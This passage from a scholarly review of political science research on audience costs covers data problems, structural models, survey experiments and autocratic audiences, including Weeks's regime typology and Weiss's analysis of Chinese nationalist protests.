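Democracies achieve their goals 55 times and other states 45 times, so a study of victories would find a democratic advantage. Yet democracies' threats work in 30 cases, compared with 35 for other states. The democratic advantage comes entirely from what happens after threats fail. Confusing victories with successful threats is a realistic concern, since Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies win an unusually large share of their wars. Democracies may be good at choosing wars or at fighting them, but neither would show that their threats are believable.

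### Errors in the dispute records

Other researchers have questioned the accuracy of the dispute data. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* (2016), spent five years trying to trace each case to historical sources. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, more than 10% of the total, because they could find no militarized incident or because the dispute duplicated another entry.

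*Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, the page for the corrected data, reports major changes to another 34% of the disputes. The changes affect who took part, how hostile each side's actions were and whether the target responded in kind. Schultz's 1999 test relies on this kind of information. We cannot tell from the number of errors which way correcting them would move the estimate, but the number is a reason not to put much weight on the estimate's exact size.

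In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), members of the project that maintains the data agreed with about 76% of the recommendations to drop or merge disputes, but challenged some of the claims that the corrections overturned earlier findings. Miller, Gibler and Little (2021) responded in *The Importance of Correct Measurement* that the project members' reanalyses contained substantial errors, and that the members had still not examined more than 10,000 other changed values. The project's members replied in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, defending their conclusion that the changes made little difference to the core findings of two published studies.

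Even if every entry were accurate, the data would still combine two kinds of event, as Gibler and Little (2017) point out in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001*. Some disputes involve military action by one state against another. Others begin when a state acts against private citizens of another country, and count as disputes because those citizens' government protests. A navy that seizes a foreign fishing boat, for example, may provoke a diplomatic complaint and no military response. The lack of a military response does not show that the boat's home government found the navy's threat credible, because the navy may not have made a threat.

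### Looking only at threats

To avoid these problems, Downes and Sechser used Sechser's data on compellent threats, which count a threat as a failure if the state that made it won by brute force. They found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states, including in statistical models that controlled for other differences between the cases.

This is better evidence about the success of threats than the earlier studies provided, because it measures what the hypothesis is about. But the sample is smaller, with only 210 episodes. If a third of the threats came from democracies, and their success rate were truly ten percentage points higher, a simple comparison of success rates in a sample this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. The null result makes a very large democratic advantage unlikely, but a moderate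 one could have gone undetected.

Selection effects could also hide a democratic advantage. Kurizaki and Whang (2014), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes & Informational Effects of Audience Costs*, count Downes and Sechser's study among those that ignore this bias, because its data contain only the threats leaders chose to make. If democratic leaders know targets will take them seriously, they may make demands an autocrat would not risk.

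For example, suppose that targets give in to 60% of minor demands from democracies and 50% of those from autocracies. For major demands, the figures are 30% and 20%. Democracies do better by ten percentage points in each case. But if two-thirds of the democracies' demands are major, compared with one-third of the autocracies', both succeed 40% of the time overall. A researcher who could not tell major demands from minor ones would conclude that regime type makes no difference.

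For harder demands to explain the null result, they would have to cancel most of the democratic advantage, and nobody has shown that they do. Schultz's 1999 prediction was also about the threats that democracies actually make. If democracies bluff less, targets should believe those threats more. So the null result does count against the hypothesis, though how much depends on how differently democracies and autocracies choose their demands. Autocrats may also be punished for backing down, as Jessica Weeks has argued, in which case democratic threats might be credible, but no more so than autocratic ones.

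### Inferring the costs from leaders' choices

Some researchers have tried to account for selection in the estimate itself, using a method called structural estimation. They start with a formal model of a crisis and estimate how large audience costs would have to be for leaders to behave as the records show they did.

Researchers can estimate the cost of backing down from leaders' decisions to bluff, even if no leader ever incurs it. Suppose a successful bluff is worth 1, and leaders bluff only when the target has at least a 40% chance of giving in. At 40%, the expected gain of 0.4 must equal the expected loss from a 60% chance of having to retreat, so a retreat must cost about 0.67. In practice, researchers do not know the value of winning or how leaders judge their chances, so they estimate these together with the cost, looking for the combination of values that makes the recorded choices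 most likely.

Kurizaki and Whang apply this method to a game in which a challenger can threaten, the target can resist, and the challenger must then fight or back down. Their 2014 presentation uses data from 93 crises between 1919 and 1939. Targets conceded in 44, while challengers stood firm in 37 and backed down in only 12. The data also include about 2,000 cases where a state made no challenge. These cases matter because a state may keep quiet for fear of having to back down later.

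*Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) reports that leaders of various regimes face audience costs, but that democratic leaders face larger ones. For leaders of highly democratic states, these costs can be large enough to make war preferable to backing down. Targets are also more likely to give in when the challenger's audience costs are larger.

The estimates in the presentation suggest that democracy makes war, as well as backing down, worse for leaders. Each additional point on the 21-point democracy scale lowers the value of backing down by 0.41 and the value of fighting by 0.37, in the model's units. Schultz had treated reluctance to fight and the ability to signal as rival accounts of democracy. Both seem to be present here, and the ability to signal is only slightly stronger.

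Kurizaki and Whang also estimate how much a target learns from a threat. When the least democratic kind of challenger makes a threat, the target's estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight rises from 40% to 60%. For the most democratic kind, it rises from 53% to 85%, an increase of 32 percentage points rather than 20. They describe this effect of audience costs on beliefs as statistically significant but not sizable.

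One weakness of this approach is that the model allows audience costs to change only in a straight line with the democracy score. The results therefore could not show whether a free press matters more than elections, or whether two equally democratic countries face very different audience costs.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco remove this assumption by estimating a separate audience cost for each country and only then comparing those costs with the countries' institutions. Their data cover 179 pairs of countries month by month from 1993 to 2007. Each month, a pair is at peace, in a crisis or at war, and each government chooses how hostile to be, considering what the other is likely to do later. The estimates depend mainly on how often each country starts disputes and how often it backs down from them.

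Democracies have larger audience costs on average, but the correlation between a country's democracy score and its estimated audience costs is only 0.18. Belarus and Turkmenistan, both autocracies, have substantial audience costs, while Bangladesh has very small ones despite a fairly high democracy score during most of the period. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco searched for the characteristics that best divide countries with large audience costs from those with small ones. The table gives the average audience costs for each resulting group, in the model's units. "More open states" includes democracies and many partly democratic countries.

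| Countries | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Autocracies with no legal provisions for removing the leader | 8 |
| Autocracies with such provisions | 12 |
| More open states with an international rival | 14 |
| More open states with no rival and a directly elected leader | 17 |
| More open states with no rival or directly elected leader, but a free press | 17 |
| More open states with none of these | 11 |

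The results for a free press fit Slantchev's argument that voters need reliable information before they can punish a leader. Many of the countries in that group are parliamentary democracies, where voters do not elect the head of government directly. The smaller costs among states with rivals are more surprising, since one might expect voters to be especially angry about giving in to an old enemy. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters under constant threat, as in South Korea, give their leaders more freedom to avoid a costly war.

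The model estimates that a larger audience cost makes a country more likely to start disputes in 81% of cases, counting each pair of countries twice, once from each side. This seems to be because the country becomes more likely to stand firm (78% of cases) and its opponent becomes more likely to back down (75%). These results are consistent with the idea that democracies use their greater credibility to take on harder disputes, although the model does not measure how hard each demand was to accept.

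Earlier statistical studies found the opposite, that states with larger audience costs start fewer disputes. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco argue that those studies missed how opponents respond to these costs. In 84% of cases, opponents become less likely to start disputes themselves.

Larger audience costs can make some pairs of countries less peaceful. In the conflict between Lebanon and Israel, a one-unit increase in Lebanon's audience cost reduces the chance of peace by about ten percentage points. Both countries become less likely to start a dispute, but their disputes last longer because Lebanon finds it harder to back down.

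Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco follow Fearon's 1994 article in defining an audience cost as what a country loses by backing down before its opponent does. A country can therefore incur this cost even if it only responded to a threat and never made one. Many later scholars count only the losses of leaders who make a threat and fail to carry it out. Kurizaki and Whang use this narrower definition, comparing a challenger that backs down with one that never made a challenge. Some of the cost that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate may fall outside the narrower definition and be the ordinary political damage from losing a confrontation.

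Neither model uses data on voters. Both use leaders' behaviour to infer that backing down is costly, and some of that cost could come from generals, rival politicians or a loss of reputation abroad. The results also assume that leaders play something like the game in the model, which the models cannot confirm. If that assumption holds, structural models can estimate costs that leaders avoid, which a simple comparison of outcomes cannot do.

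### Which democracies, and which disputes

The variation in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates suggests another reason why studies comparing all democracies with all other states disagree. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum gave this reason in *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places* (2014), arguing that a democracy can generate audience costs only if the public is likely to find out that its leader has made an empty threat. This requires opposition parties with a reason to expose the leader, and media that reach enough people for the criticism to matter.

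Potter and Baum found evidence in records of international disputes that democracies with both strong oppositions and wide access to the media were better able to make credible threats. Researchers who group these democracies with those that have weak oppositions or limited media access could find little or no average effect. Potter and Baum's argument combines Schultz's emphasis on the opposition with Slantchev's emphasis on the media, so it does not isolate the effect of voters' anger at a broken threat.

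The effect of audience costs may also depend on the type of dispute. Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, argue that earlier research neglected the context in which audience costs should make a difference. These costs can help when a crisis continues because one side doubts the other's resolve, but they are less useful when a target believes the threat and doubts that the challenger will keep its side of a bargain. A government that expects further demands after it complies may resist even a threat it believes, and such cases would count as failures for the challenger in any study of success rates.

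In *Ballots and Blackmail*, Poznansky and Scroggs (2016) studied whether the democratic peace extends to coercion, using data on militarized compellent threats. They found that pairs of democracies were significantly less likely than other pairs to make such threats against each other, and the result held with several statistical methods.

This is at odds with one of Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's findings. They find that democracies are less inclined to go to war with each other, but they see little sign that democracies avoid crises. The studies cover different events, which may explain some of the disagreement. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco include many kinds of military incident between 1993 and 2007, whereas Poznansky and Scroggs look for explicit demands backed by force. Two democracies could confront each other at sea without either demanding that the other give something up.

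Democracies rarely threaten each other, and there are several possible explanations. Democratic governments may consider such threats illegitimate, they may have fewer serious disagreements, or each may expect the other to stand firm. Only the last of these has much to do with audience costs. Because such threats are rare, researchers who measure how often democratic threats succeed are mostly measuring how autocracies and partly democratic states respond.

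## Survey experiments on whether voters punish empty threats

Leaders who expect voters to punish a retreat try to avoid one, so historical records contain few of the cases that would best test the theory. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz avoided this selection effect by presenting survey respondents with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varying what the president did. Americans disapproved more of a president who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out. Several later experiments found the same, but researchers disagree about why people disapprove, and it is unclear how much their disapproval would matter to a leader.

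### An invented invasion

Before Tomz's experiment, scholars disagreed about how the public would react to an empty threat. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes three views. Some scholars, like Fearon and Smith, expected voters to punish a leader who backed down. Others expected no reaction, either because voters understand that bluffing can be sensible or because they care only about how the crisis turns out. A few thought voters might reward a leader for at least trying.

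In 2004, Tomz tested whether voters punish empty threats in an internet survey of a representative sample of 1,127 American adults. All read that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half then read that the president stayed out, and the other half that the president threatened to use force but did not use it. In both versions the invader took over its neighbour, so only the president's conduct differed.

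Each respondent read one of the two versions, chosen at random, so the two halves of the sample should have been alike on average in their politics and attitudes to war. If they judged the president differently, the empty threat is the likely reason.

Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points.

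Tomz also varied the invader's power, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and prosperity. The penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions, although its size depended on the power and interests involved. People throughout the population punished the empty threat, and politically active citizens punished it most. Most later experiments also used American respondents, but Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a penalty in Britain (*Audience Costs among the British Public*, 2013), and other researchers have looked for one in China and Russia.

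The penalty was larger when the president went further before backing down, but Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that this was true only once American forces had started fighting. Tomz found no sign that voters punished a retreat more after a display of force than after a verbal threat alone. This is a problem for Fearon's 1994 model, in which the audience cost grows while the two sides are still deciding whether to fight. If leaders cannot raise the audience cost until fighting starts, it cannot help them show resolve before then.

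### Wording, and the alternative of war

Trager and Vavreck thought that leaders might increase voters' punishment for backing down through their choice of words. In their first experiment, part of a large national survey in 2006, 40% of respondents approved of a president who stayed out of a hypothetical invasion. Approval was 25% if the president had first said the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% if the president had first said the US military would protect the smaller country.

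The president therefore lost 24 points for breaking a specific promise and about 15 for breaking a vague one. This supports Fearon's assumption that leaders can choose how firmly to commit themselves. Trager and Vavreck expect real presidents to have less precise control, because journalists and rival politicians also affect how the public interprets a statement.

Their second experiment, in October 2008, used the same specific promise. This time 35% approved of staying out and 24% approved of backing down, a penalty of 11 points, compared with 24 points in the first experiment. The two scenarios were worded slightly differently, and Trager and Vavreck do not compare them directly. But because the penalties differed this much in similar experiments, no single figure should be treated as the size of the American audience cost.

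The second experiment also included presidents who went to war. This matters because a leader whose threat has failed must either back down or fight. Approval was 55% for a president who fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 troops and drove the invader back. A president who lost as many troops but failed to drive the invader back still had 40% approval, compared with 24% for one who backed down.

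In the one-round game described earlier, an unresolved challenger fights if backing down would be worse for it than war. These results suggest that public opinion could make backing down worse for a president than war, even a war the president expected to lose.

Trager and Vavreck note that people may prefer peace on the eve of a war and still think less of a president who backs down than of one who fights, so this does not mean that the public wants the war. The experiment may also make losing look less damaging than it is, because respondents read a single sentence reporting 4,000 deaths instead of following a failing war for a year.

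### Disapproval of the threat itself

A president who makes an empty threat both threatens war and goes back on a public statement. Tomz compares this president with one who stayed out of the conflict, which cannot show which of the two actions people dislike. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for threatening force, which they call a belligerence cost.

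To separate inconsistency from other reasons for disapproval, some survey experiments add a president who makes a threat and carries it out. If people rate this president below one who stayed out, inconsistency cannot be the reason. Any further drop in ratings for a president who threatens and backs down is the inconsistency cost.

Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. They find that hawkish people mostly object to the retreat, while dovish people are more likely to object to the threat, so the balance between the two objections depends on the leader's constituency.

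The invented approval figures below show why this matters. Half the voters are doves and half are hawks.

| What the president does | Doves | Hawks | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Threatens and fights | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Threatens and backs down | 35% | 25% | 30% |

Tomz's comparison would find a penalty in both groups, 25 points among doves and 15 among hawks. Once the president has made the threat, backing down leaves support only 5 points lower than fighting would among doves, but 35 points lower among hawks. A president who relies on doves loses most of the 25 points by making the threat and has little political reason to carry it out, while one who relies on hawks has a strong reason to fight.

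Only the inconsistency cost therefore ties a leader's hands, making it harder to back down. The belligerence cost is closer to a sunk cost, because making an unpopular threat may show the target that the leader cares about the issue.

In trade disputes, voters may object more to the threat than to backing down. *Trade Rage* describes an experiment in which a president confronts China, Canada or an unnamed country over a trade deficit. Americans disapproved of the president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down. Results from experiments about invasions may therefore be a poor guide to economic coercion.

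Other critics doubt that these experiments measure concern about the country's reputation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the earlier scenarios mix several reasons for disapproval, including incompetence. A president who threatens an invader, is ignored and then does nothing may simply seem to have planned badly.

*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject. If so, an experiment about an invasion might measure the same irritation as one about taxes.

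A leader who backs down from a threat would lose support whether voters dislike all inconsistency or worry about competence. But the reason matters for predicting when voters will forgive a retreat, because those who dislike all inconsistency should be harder to satisfy.

### Backing out and backing in

If people dislike inconsistency in general, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Woodrow Wilson did this in 1917, after campaigning on keeping the United States out of the First World War. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) compared this kind of reversal with an empty threat in an experiment on 2,226 Americans recruited online. As in Tomz's experiment, the scenario was that one country had invaded another.

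| What the president said at first | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Used force | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |
| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Did not use force | 29% |
| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Did not use force, citing new information | 65% |
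| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Used force | 53% |

Without new information, a president who backed out of a threat scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who backed into the war scored 12 points lower than one who threatened force and then used it. Each comparison is between presidents who ended up doing the same thing, so the penalty comes from the earlier statement.

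The table also allows a version of Kertzer and Brutger's comparison. A president who threatened force and used it did about as well as one who stayed out, at 53% and 51%. These figures show no sign of a belligerence cost on average, although the reactions of hawks and doves may have cancelled out, as they do in the invented example.

Levy and colleagues asked further questions to find out why the penalties differed. Backing out raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. Both reversals raised by more than 30 points the share who thought other countries would doubt future American promises. The penalties apparently differed because backing out made the president look more incompetent, not because it did more damage to American credibility.

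This fits Smith's theory that voters punish a retreat because it is evidence of low ability. It is not strong support, since the questions overlap and respondents may have understood them differently.

Respondents may also have given the president who backed in the benefit of the doubt. When the scenario did not mention new information, they were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received some after backing in than after backing out. They may also have taken "the United States would stay out" to mean only that it would stay out for now.

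*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021. Americans again punished backing out, but they were no less supportive of a president who backed in than of one who was consistent. This suggests that a general dislike of inconsistency does not fully explain why people punish empty threats. In 2017, President Trump ordered air strikes on Syria after years of opposing them, and Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in the *Washington Post* that his supporters did not care about the reversal. This case supports the same conclusion, but more weakly than the experiment does, because a president's own supporters tend to be forgiving.

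The difference could matter for coercion, because a challenger also needs the target to believe its assurance that it will not attack if the target complies. If voters punish leaders for failing to attack but not for attacking after a promise of restraint, audience costs will make threats more believable but have little effect on whether targets believe assurances. The experiments test this only indirectly, because the president in them promises unconditionally to stay out of a war between two other countries, whereas an assurance is made to the target and depends on whether it complies.

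### Ways to escape the penalty

A good explanation can help a president a lot, as the table shows. Approval of the president who backed out rose from 29% to 65% when respondents read that new information had shown involvement was not in the American interest and that military experts agreed. This president was more popular than both one who had stayed out all along and one who had carried out the threat. For a president who backed in, new information raised approval by only 10 points.

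Levy and colleagues took the wording from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who first tested this explanation in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In that experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33% approved of one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation removed the penalty for backing down but did not clearly raise approval above what the president would have had by staying out.

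The explanation combined new intelligence with the agreement of experts, and either might have reduced the penalty. Levy and colleagues tested them separately in a follow-up survey and found that both reduced it, new intelligence slightly more.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether leaders who back down can reduce the penalty simply by appealing to the national interest. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment between the 2016 election and Trump's inauguration, in which the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "the President". Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. In an earlier experiment by Trager and Vavreck, the president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and promised diplomatic pressure instead,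 but this did not reduce the penalty.

It is not clear why these results differ. An appeal to the national interest, unlike new information, does not explain why the president made the threat in the first place. That might explain Trager and Vavreck's result, but not why the appeal worked for Trump and Obama.

Explanations for backing down probably work better in surveys than in politics. Respondents had no reason to doubt that the president had new information or that the experts agreed. A real president's opponents could dispute both, and the public would have to decide whom to believe. Still, a target that expects a leader to find an acceptable excuse has less reason to believe the threat.

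A leader might also satisfy voters by doing much less than the threat implied. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, Shandler (2026) asked people to judge a president who responded with either cyberattacks or conventional force. Respondents considered even brief cyberattacks with little practical effect enough to fulfil a threat of force.

For Shandler, this gives leaders a way out of a crisis without war or a political penalty. But foreign governments may learn the same thing about voters. If a government can keep its word with a minor cyberattack, a public threat commits it to little more.

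### Parties and presidents

Evers and colleagues found that Republicans punished Trump as much as Democrats did for backing down from a threat. Trager and Vavreck also found that party had no effect on the basic audience cost.

In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, support or criticism from the opposition in Congress had no measurable effect on how much the president's choice of words affected the audience cost. They note that Schultz's model, by contrast, implies a larger audience cost when the opposition has not supported the president. Their result does not contradict Schultz's main argument that a foreign government can learn from what the opposition does.

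The president's party affected approval more when the president went to war. After a lost war, 47% approved of a Democratic president and 34% of a Republican, compared with 37% and 34% after staying out. A Democratic president did better by losing a war than by avoiding one. Trager and Vavreck attribute this to the parties' reputations. Voters expect Democrats to be reluctant to fight, so they are more likely to assume that a Democrat who goes to war had no alternative. A Republican who chooses peace benefits in the same way.

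This pattern was clearest among independent voters. About 65% of them disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out, while 23% disapproved of a Republican who did the same. But only 47 independents read a scenario in which the president stayed out, so these percentages are very rough.

Support from the other party also helped most when it was surprising. In the larger 2006 experiment, Republican support in Congress raised approval by 9 points for a Democratic president who stayed out, while Democratic support raised it by only 2 points for a Republican president who did the same.

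If backing down hurts presidents of both parties equally but a lost war hurts Republicans more, a Democrat has more reason than a Republican to carry out the same threat. A foreign government would then have more reason to believe the threat from a Democrat, even though both presidents lead the same democracy.

### From disapproval to a leader's incentives

These surveys ask people whether they approve of how a president handled one crisis. A president deciding whether to back down cares about much more, including an election that may be years away. Tomz, Trager and Vavreck, and Levy and colleagues all asked respondents for their opinions right after the story, so their results do not show how long the disapproval would last.

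The survey experiments also do not show how many votes a leader would lose by making an empty threat. Suppose that an empty threat turns 16 in every 100 voters against the leader's handling of a crisis, and that one in eight of these voters switches to the other candidate. The leader loses two votes per hundred and the opponent gains two, so the gap between them changes by four points. This could decide a close election, but many elections are not that close. If the 16 would never have voted for the leader, the leader would lose no votes.

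Party loyalty can outweigh an audience cost. In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, 56% of Democratic respondents approved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 17% approved of a Republican who did the same. This 39-point gap is more than three times the 11 points of approval that presidents in that experiment lost by backing down.

Some historical evidence also suggests that crises have little effect on whether leaders keep their jobs. Trager and Vavreck cite work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war or staying out of a crisis than after losing a war.

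This could mean that voters have mostly forgotten about a crisis by the next election or care more about other things. But it could also be a selection effect, since leaders may avoid wars they could not politically survive losing.

A leader who believes that voters will punish an empty threat may avoid making one even if the belief is wrong. In 2006, Tomz and three Stanford students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in an experiment like the one in the United States. Of those who read that a prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% thought most British voters would disapprove, compared with 15% when the prime minister had stayed out.

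The groups had only 27 and 20 members, so the true difference could be between about 19 and 66 points. Even the low end would mean that politicians expect some penalty. The interviews do not show whether the penalty would be large enough to make a prime minister go to war, or what the foreign government facing the threat would expect.

Tomz and the students also asked the politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. Of the politicians, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% chose the dictator, and 22% saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator argued that dictators have nobody to share the blame with and depend on looking strong. Many also pointed out that a dictator who falls from power is often killed, while a defeated prime minister can retire.

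## Autocrats who also pay for backing down

A dictator has reason to fear backing down only if somebody can remove him for it. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that somebody can in many autocracies, because most autocrats depend on officials, officers or relatives with the power to remove them. Most scholars of audience costs had assumed that autocrats answer to almost nobody because voters cannot remove them.

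### Three conditions for an audience cost

Weeks argues that a leader can generate audience costs if three things are true. A domestic group must be able and willing to act together against the leader. That group must think worse of a leader who threatens and retreats than of one who never made the threat. And foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

Elections make the first condition easy to meet. In an autocracy, each official wants to join a plot only if others will too. Suppose a plot needs two officials, and each values their present position at 4. If both join, the plot succeeds and each gets 10. If only one joins, the leader's secret police catch that official, who gets −20. Each should then join only if the chance that the other will join is above 80%. If the leader has no police of his own, so that a failed plotter gets −2 instead, the threshold falls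 to 50%. The two can also talk more safely and find out what the other intends.

Officials who owe their positions to the leader may not join even a plot that is sure to succeed. If they expect the next leader to dismiss them, success might be worth only 3 to them, less than they have now.

Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, the secret police, which he did not control. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Stalin had controlled the secret police and could arrest or kill officials at will.

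On the second condition, Weeks relies on the same two reasons that other theorists give for voters: a bluff damages the country's credibility, or it suggests that the leader is incompetent. She sees no reason why party officials or generals should care less about either than voters do. This assumption is plausible, but her statistical test does not examine it.

The third condition is fairly easy to meet. A foreign government only needs to know that officials could punish the leader, not what they think about a particular dispute. Anyone who read the London *Times* in the early 1960s could have learned that Khrushchev's position was insecure. Schultz's theory requires more, because the target has to see whether the opposition supports the specific threat.

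### Which autocrats have an audience

To apply these conditions, Weeks starts from a classification of dictatorships by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In single-party regimes, the party controls most access to office, so officials do not depend entirely on the leader. Military regimes usually have a hierarchy that the leader cannot fill with friends. Argentina's junta, for example, removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Both kinds of regime should be able to generate audience costs.

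In theory, leaders of personalist regimes do not face audience costs, because they control the security services and decide who gets high office. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he gave powerful posts to relatives. Foreigners could see that nobody was able to punish him.

Monarchies differ in whether the royal family can restrain the king. In a dynastic monarchy, the family governs together and can do so. In a nondynastic one, such as Iran under the Shah, the king keeps his relatives out of important posts and rules much like a personalist dictator.

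Weeks also expects weak audience costs in any regime less than three years old, including new democracies. People at home might well be able to remove the leader, but foreigners cannot yet tell whether the regime follows its official rules.

She uses the militarized dispute data from 1946 to 1999 and, like Schultz, counts a target as resisting if it responded with military action. When she puts all autocracies in one group, democracies meet less resistance than autocracies, as Schultz found. She then separates the autocracies and adjusts for military capabilities, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

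| Type of challenger | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | about 27% |
| Mixed regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Personalist regimes, new democracies and unstable autocracies met significantly more resistance than stable democracies. Nondynastic monarchies also seemed to meet more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

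These estimates could explain why the earlier studies found a general democratic advantage. If half of all autocratic challengers were personalist and half were single-party, targets would resist autocracies about 37% of the time on average. Democracies would then appear to do ten points better than autocracies, even though they did no better than single-party regimes.

The evidence that other autocracies match democracies is uneven. Military regimes did ten points worse than democracies. Weeks cannot rule out that this gap is due to chance, but this does not show that the two are equal. The "mixed" group contains regimes that fit no other category, including post-Soviet states, Iran after 1979 and South Africa under apartheid. Weeks expects these regimes to do well only because nothing suggests that their leaders have unusual control over officials, so their low figure is a weak test of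 her theory.

Personalist regimes might also meet resistance because they are weak. Dictators who fear a coup often weaken their own armies, and the standard measures of military power may miss this. Weeks replies that measured military power did not predict resistance even among the other regimes, where the measures should be more reliable. Her results also held when she left out countries with many disputes, such as the Soviet Union, China and Iraq.

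Her test has the same weaknesses as Schultz's, but her conclusion would help explain why Downes and Sechser found no democratic advantage. It also fits Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's later estimate that autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader have larger audience costs.

Believable threats from single-party states are harder to explain with Schultz's mechanism, which relies on an opposition to make threats believable, because these states usually ban opposition parties.

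### Allowing and stopping protest in China

Weeks is mainly concerned with officials inside the regime who can remove its leader. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss looks instead at the public. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), she argues that an autocratic government can show its resolve by letting people protest against a foreign country.

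Any large protest is dangerous for such a government. People who protest against a foreign country learn how many others will join them, and they may turn on their own leaders if those leaders look weak. Protests are also much easier to prevent than to stop once they have spread to several cities.

A government that allows protest runs some of this risk whatever the foreign country does, which resembles sinking costs. It also ties its hands, because concessions are more dangerous while angry crowds are in the streets. Stopping a protest sends the opposite signal, because angering patriotic citizens suggests that the government really does want to settle.

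The tactic works only if the foreign government prefers the present leaders to whoever might replace them. In *Powerful Patriots* (2008), an earlier dissertation on the same subject, Weiss argues that foreign governments usually do, because a nationalist uprising would probably bring a more belligerent government to power.

Two crises between China and the United States illustrate the choice. On May 8, 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. China's leaders met that morning and decided to guide the public reaction rather than forcibly prevent it. Tens of thousands of students demonstrated that afternoon. Protesters set fire to the American consul general's residence in Chengdu and nearly overran the embassy in Beijing.

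The next day the official *People's Daily* reported that the police had approved the Beijing protests, and more people joined in. By that afternoon the leadership had become more worried about stability at home. President Clinton publicly apologized on May 10. On May 11 Chinese media reported the American apologies for the first time and urged people to return to their normal duties.

On April 1, 2001, an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Students again wanted to demonstrate, but this time the authorities told them to stay on campus and told the media to tone down their coverage. Weiss testified to a US government commission that this helped reassure the new Bush administration while the two sides negotiated the crew's release (*China's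 Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas*, 2013).

The public was angry both times, but in 2001 the government prevented street protests. This counts against the idea that Chinese leaders cannot control nationalist crowds. The pattern is also hard to explain as the government using protests to distract people from problems at home, since a distraction would have been just as useful in 2001.

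The protests' effect on the Americans is less clear. In the dissertation, Weiss concluded that the Chinese government had undermined its own signal in 1999 by managing the protests too visibly. One student official at Tsinghua University described filling a quota of protesters and arranging bread and water for them. American officials discounted the danger and warned that they would make no concessions on China's entry into the World Trade Organization. According to the more positive 2013 testimony, the demonstrations conveyed China's determination to stand up to the United States.

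Clinton's apology does not settle the matter, because the United States had called the bombing a mistake from the start and might have apologized anyway. The two crises also differed in other ways. Weiss suggests in the dissertation that Chinese leaders allowed protests in 1999 partly because they expected the Americans to give way, and prevented them in 2001 because they expected the Americans to stand firm. China did not threaten military action in either case, so comparing them cannot show that protest makes a compellent threat succeed.

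### Experiments on Chinese and Russian citizens

Weiss's theory assumes that Chinese citizens would be angry if their government backed down. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) tested this in three surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. The first two surveys repeated Tomz's experiment, with China in place of the United States.

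In the two Chinese surveys combined, the share of respondents who disapproved was 12 percentage points higher for an empty threat than for staying out, compared with Tomz's figure of 16 points for Americans. The Chinese estimate is somewhat uncertain, because it was 14 points in one survey and only 6 in the other. Most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, while the government's supporters mostly stayed loyal.

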